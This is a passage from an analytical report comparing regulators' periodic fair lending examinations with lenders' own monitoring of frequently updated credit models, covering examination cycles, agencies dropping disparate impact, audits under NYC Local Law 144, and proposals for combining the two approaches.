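The CFPB (2026) has temporarily adopted the interagency manual for its own examinations. It also uses questionnaires, the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Baseline Review Modules* (CFPB, 2026), to find out how lenders manage fair lending risk and to decide where to look more closely. The agency updated them on July 23, 2026, two days after its new Regulation B took effect. The update removed references to disparate impact and some questions about neighborhoods, but kept the five modules, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026).

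Every baseline review includes the module on compliance management, which asks how often the lender monitors for fair lending problems, what it last found and what it did about them. Examiners then rate the lender's monitoring and audits on a scale from "strong" to "critically deficient". They add the module on models only if it fits the scope of the review. That module asks:

- how often the lender revalidates its models
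- whether it tests them for fair lending risk, how often and with what results
- whether it evaluates their performance by protected group
- whether anyone has tested the models it gets from third parties

These questions would expose a lender that never tests its models, but they are less likely to expose one that tests every release and compares it only with the previous one. The models module has no questions about how often the lender updates a model or what baseline it uses, so an examiner looking for discrimination that builds up slowly has to think to ask about these things.

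### How many releases fall between examinations

Under the November 2025 schedule in the FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2025), most small banks go more than five years between regular examinations. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance and Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Examination Mandates*, a policy from January 2014, sets shorter intervals. Both agencies' examinations cover consumer compliance as a whole, including fair lending. The table applies the two schedules to well-rated banks that update a model every month.

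| Regulator | Bank's assets | Monthly releases between examinations | Share in use during the 12 months sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | Up to $350 million | 66–78 | 15–18% |
| FDIC | $350 million to $3 billion | 54–66 | 18–22% |
| FDIC | Over $3 billion | 24–36 | 33–50% |
| Federal Reserve | Under $350 million | 48–60 | 20–25% |
| Federal Reserve | $350 million to $1 billion | 36 | 33% |
| Federal Reserve | $1 billion or more | 24 | 50% |

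If a bank has far more applications than the largest sample requires, examiners draw the files from a shorter period, which can cover a much smaller share of the model's releases. If the model is updated monthly, a three-month period would include only three releases. The interagency manual advises choosing a period when the lender's standards were most representative of the whole year, but there may be no such period if the model changes that often.

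On its two longer cycles, the FDIC also conducts a *mid-point risk analysis* about halfway between examinations. Examiners then visit the bank only if they have a "sufficient, articulable reason" why a review can't wait. The Federal Reserve can examine a bank of any size early if significant changes raise immediate concern. It may also place banks with more than about $10 billion in assets under what it calls continuous supervision. This is a series of reviews of particular subjects, usually with one overall report a year, so it doesn't necessarily track lending decisions from month to month.

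The OCC has to examine every bank on site every 12 to 18 months, but these general examinations no longer have to include fair lending at most banks. Until the end of 2025, agency policy required a fair lending risk assessment in each cycle. OCC's *Examinations* (2025) dropped this requirement for community banks (those with up to $30 billion in assets) and left the decision to examiners. General examinations are also becoming less frequent for some banks. OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026) announced that well-rated banks with up to $6 billion in assets, rather than $3 billion, can qualify for the 18-month cycle.

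The OCC carried out no fair lending examinations for several months. In an internal email of October 8, 2025, it postponed them until after January 31, 2026 and told staff to stop pending reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Pauses Fair Lending Exams Even as It Probes ‘Debanking’* (2025). Its stated reasons were that other departments were reassessing their priorities and that it was reorganizing its examination teams, according to Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*.

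The CFPB expected to conduct fewer than 70 examinations in 2026 across banks, financial technology companies, debt collectors and credit reporting companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB to Slash Examinations, Switch to All-Virtual Reviews* (2026). Orrick (2026) compares this with an average of more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024, but that term may include more than full examinations, so the decline could be smaller than these figures suggest. Examinations, which used to take eight weeks, will also get shorter, as Consumer Finance Monitor reports. A nonbank lender has no bank regulator, so if the CFPB doesn't examine it, probably no federal agency will.

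### What examiners could find in the records

Examiners who calculated approval rates from a full year of records would have far more data than a lender comparing two months. In the earlier twelve-month example, the protected group's approval rate falls by six percentage points in a year. If examiners compared the year before the fall with a year after it, the change would be about 12 standard errors. At a lender with a tenth of the applicants, it would still be about 3.7 standard errors, compared with 1.1 if only two months were compared.

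The disadvantage of periodic examinations is the delay. Suppose the decline starts just after an examination at a bank with a 24-month cycle. By the next examination, 2,220 protected applicants will have lost approval, compared with 210 by month 6, when the lender's CUSUM would have raised its alarm. With a 36-month cycle, the number rises to 3,660.

The timing of the visit also affects what examiners see. If they arrive at the end of the year in which the approval rate fell, their 12 months of records will combine all twelve releases and show an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.90, although the latest release has an AIR of 0.85. If they arrive a year later, they will find a steady AIR of 0.85 and won't see the decline unless they also have the earlier figures. Examiners consider the results of past examinations when they set the scope of a new one, but the interagency manual's instructions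 for that step don't include comparing a lender's AIR with its AIR at the last visit.

### Examiners no longer look for disparate impact

More frequent examinations would help only if examiners were looking for disparate impact. Under the OCC's July 2025 bulletin, examiners must stop looking for it, and they may no longer request or review a bank's own analysis of its disparate impact risk or follow up on the findings.

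The FDIC followed in August 2025 and now evaluates potential discrimination only through evidence of disparate treatment, according to Reg Report's *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’* (2025). The NCUA removed disparate impact from its examiner guide the same month (Reg Report, *‘Disparate impact’ being written out of NCUA exam, supervision processes*, 2025). The CFPB (2025) also stopped using it in supervision and enforcement, well before it changed Regulation B. In a 2026 letter, Senators Warren, Van Hollen and colleagues urged the OCC, FDIC and NCUA to restore disparate impact to their manuals.

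The Federal Reserve may be the exception, as it had made no similar announcement when Bank Director compared the agencies' positions. At a December 2025 webinar, it listed redlining, pricing disparities and weak compliance systems among its examiners' concerns, according to Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed’s 2025 Interagency Webinar*. It is unclear from that list whether an examiner would object to a neutral model with a growing approval gap.

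Even before these changes, the interagency manual did not tell examiners to plan examinations around disparate impact, and only offered guidance in case they came across it. Yet a lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that regulators expected the lender to search for less discriminatory alternatives and document the search. Lenders seem to have learned this from dealing with examiners, not from the manual. The agencies' new policies could therefore change lenders' behavior more than the edits to the manuals suggest.

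Examiners can still look for proxies, which count as disparate treatment. But a widening approval gap is often the first sign that model updates have created a proxy, and OCC examiners can't ask for the bank's analysis of that gap, though they can look for disparate treatment in the mortgage data that lenders must report. A proxy that formed over twelve updates without anyone choosing it would leave little of the direct evidence of intent that the CFPB now looks for.

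### What examinations can do and monitoring cannot

Relman Colfax could test Upstart's model only because Upstart agreed, whereas regulators can require the lenders they supervise to show their records. Regulators have less direct power over vendors. Fair lending law doesn't cover companies that only sell credit scores, as Black and colleagues note, so examiners may have to get a vendor's records through the lender.

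Examiners can also judge a lender's reasons for a disparity. A monitor can show that Black applicants' approval rate fell after a vendor added a variable, but someone still has to decide whether the variable has a legitimate purpose and whether the lender rejected a good alternative. The lender's own fairness team can assess this, but it can only advise. A regulator can order the lender to correct a problem and can take enforcement action if the lender doesn't.

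Regulators can also compare lenders, whereas each bank sees only its own results. If the adverse impact ratio (AIR) falls in the same month at ten banks that use the same vendor's model, the vendor's update is the likely cause.

Examinations also affect lenders between visits, because lenders test their models mainly out of fear of the next one. One participant in the interviews by Black and colleagues had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and believed insurers would not do it unless required to. But this fear mainly encourages lenders to test for what they expect examiners to check. An engineer said lenders saw little need to test for traits other than race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied. If lenders apply the same reasoning to disparate impact, some will stop monitoring it now that most examiners don't ask about it. The interviews took place too early to show whether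 this has happened.

### What monitoring can do and examinations cannot

Monitoring covers every release and can catch a problem while it is still fairly easy to fix. If an alarm goes off in month 6, the lender has a few recent updates to investigate and can go back to an older release that may still predict defaults well. An examiner who arrives after three years has to investigate 36 updates, and the vendor may have deleted most of the old releases.

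The main weakness of continuous monitoring is that the lender runs the monitor, sets its limits and keeps the results, so it can prevent an alarm without falsifying anything. If the lender in the example resets the CUSUM every three months, using the latest approval gap as the new starting point, the expected total never rises much above 1, while the alarm limit is 4. The approval rate can then fall by six points in a year without an alarm. A manager might defend the resets as keeping the baseline up to date.

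A lender can also run a good monitor and ignore its alarms, and nobody outside the company will necessarily find out.

| | Periodic examination | Monitoring by the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Usually two to six and a half years between visits to well-rated banks on a fixed schedule | About six months in the twelve-month example |
| Sensitivity to small steps | Can detect their combined effect if examiners compare approval rates from different years | Adds up changes too small to detect one at a time |
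| Independence | High, though the agency's policy determines what examiners look for | Low, unless someone outside the company checks the settings and results |
| Cost | Weeks of work for examiners and the lender's staff | Little computing, but staff have to investigate alarms |
| Coverage of small lenders | Visits are rare, and there may be too few files to compare | Any lender can do it, but one with 1,000 applicants a month might wait a year for an alarm |

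Neither method covers small lenders well. The interagency manual lets examiners skip the file comparison if a lender denied too few protected applicants or approved too few control applicants in the past 12 months. Pooling several years of decisions would enlarge the sample, but it would also mix decisions from many model releases. A small lender is better off scoring its saved applications with both an old and a new release, as described earlier.

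### Yearly audits under New York City's Local Law 144

A yearly audit by an outsider is a compromise between the two. New York City has required such audits in hiring since July 2023 under Local Law 144. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which resembles the AIR but compares each group with the one with the highest selection rate.

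There is little evidence that the law works. According to Black and colleagues, studies of it have mostly examined how many employers seem to comply, how well they do so, and which weaknesses might explain the law's "lack of efficacy". These studies suggest that employers may not carry out or publish audits even when a law requires them. They don't show whether a yearly audit can catch a bias that builds up through updates.

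The law makes that difficult. It doesn't require a new audit when a vendor updates its tool, so a tool that changes every month could go through eleven more releases before the next audit. For the reason described above, an audit based on a full year of records would also report a ratio of 0.90 when the current release is at 0.85. And the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

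Employers also have less reason than lenders to fear an inspection. Black and colleagues consider routine supervision the key feature of fair lending regulation and note that recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination almost entirely lack it. If they are right, replacing examinations with yearly audits would remove much of the pressure on lenders to test for discrimination.

### Combining the two

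Examiners could start from the lender's monitoring records instead of a sample of loan files. The CFPB already asks for recent results and corrective actions in its modules. The interagency manual also lets examiners shorten parts of an examination if the lender has done a suitable self-evaluation, which rewards lenders for monitoring.

To make sure the reward goes to lenders that monitor well, examiners would need to check the starting gap, the alarm limit, any resets, and the lender's response to each alarm. They should also recalculate the monthly approval rates from the original decisions, which takes little computing once they have the data. This would expose the quarterly resets in the example. But under current policy, OCC examiners can't review such records if they concern disparate impact, so they can't credit a national bank for careful monitoring or criticize it for ignoring its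 alarms.

An alarm could also prompt an earlier examination. The FDIC could do this through its mid-point analysis and the Federal Reserve through its power to bring examinations forward, but the regulator has to know about the alarm. If lenders had to report alarms, some would probably raise their alarm limits to avoid an early examination, so the regulator would have to set the limits itself.

The regulator would also have to handle false alarms. If 1,000 lenders each ran the CUSUM described earlier for five groups, it should expect about 180 false alarms a year, more than twice the number of examinations the CFPB expected to conduct in 2026. Raising the limit from 4 to 5 would cut the number to about 65. For most alarms, it would be better to send the lender a letter asking for an explanation, and to conduct an examination only if the answer is poor or the gap keeps growing.

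Late examinations would be much more useful if the lender kept a copy of every release. After five years, an examiner could score one fixed file of applications with all 60 releases and see when the approval gap grew and which updates contributed most. The examiner would no longer have to infer the model's earlier behavior from the last 12 months of records. The fixed file would not show changes in who applied, so the lender would also have to keep its monthly approval rates.

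Current record-keeping rules are too weak for examiners to trace a slow decline in the approval rate. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer loan applications for only 25 months after they notify the applicant of a decision. An FDIC examiner who arrives 54 months after the last examination may find no applications from the first 29 months. If the decline began early in that period, the missing applications are needed to show where the approval rate started. The simplest remedy would be to make lenders keep the model releases, a sample of applications and the monitoring results until the next examination is over.
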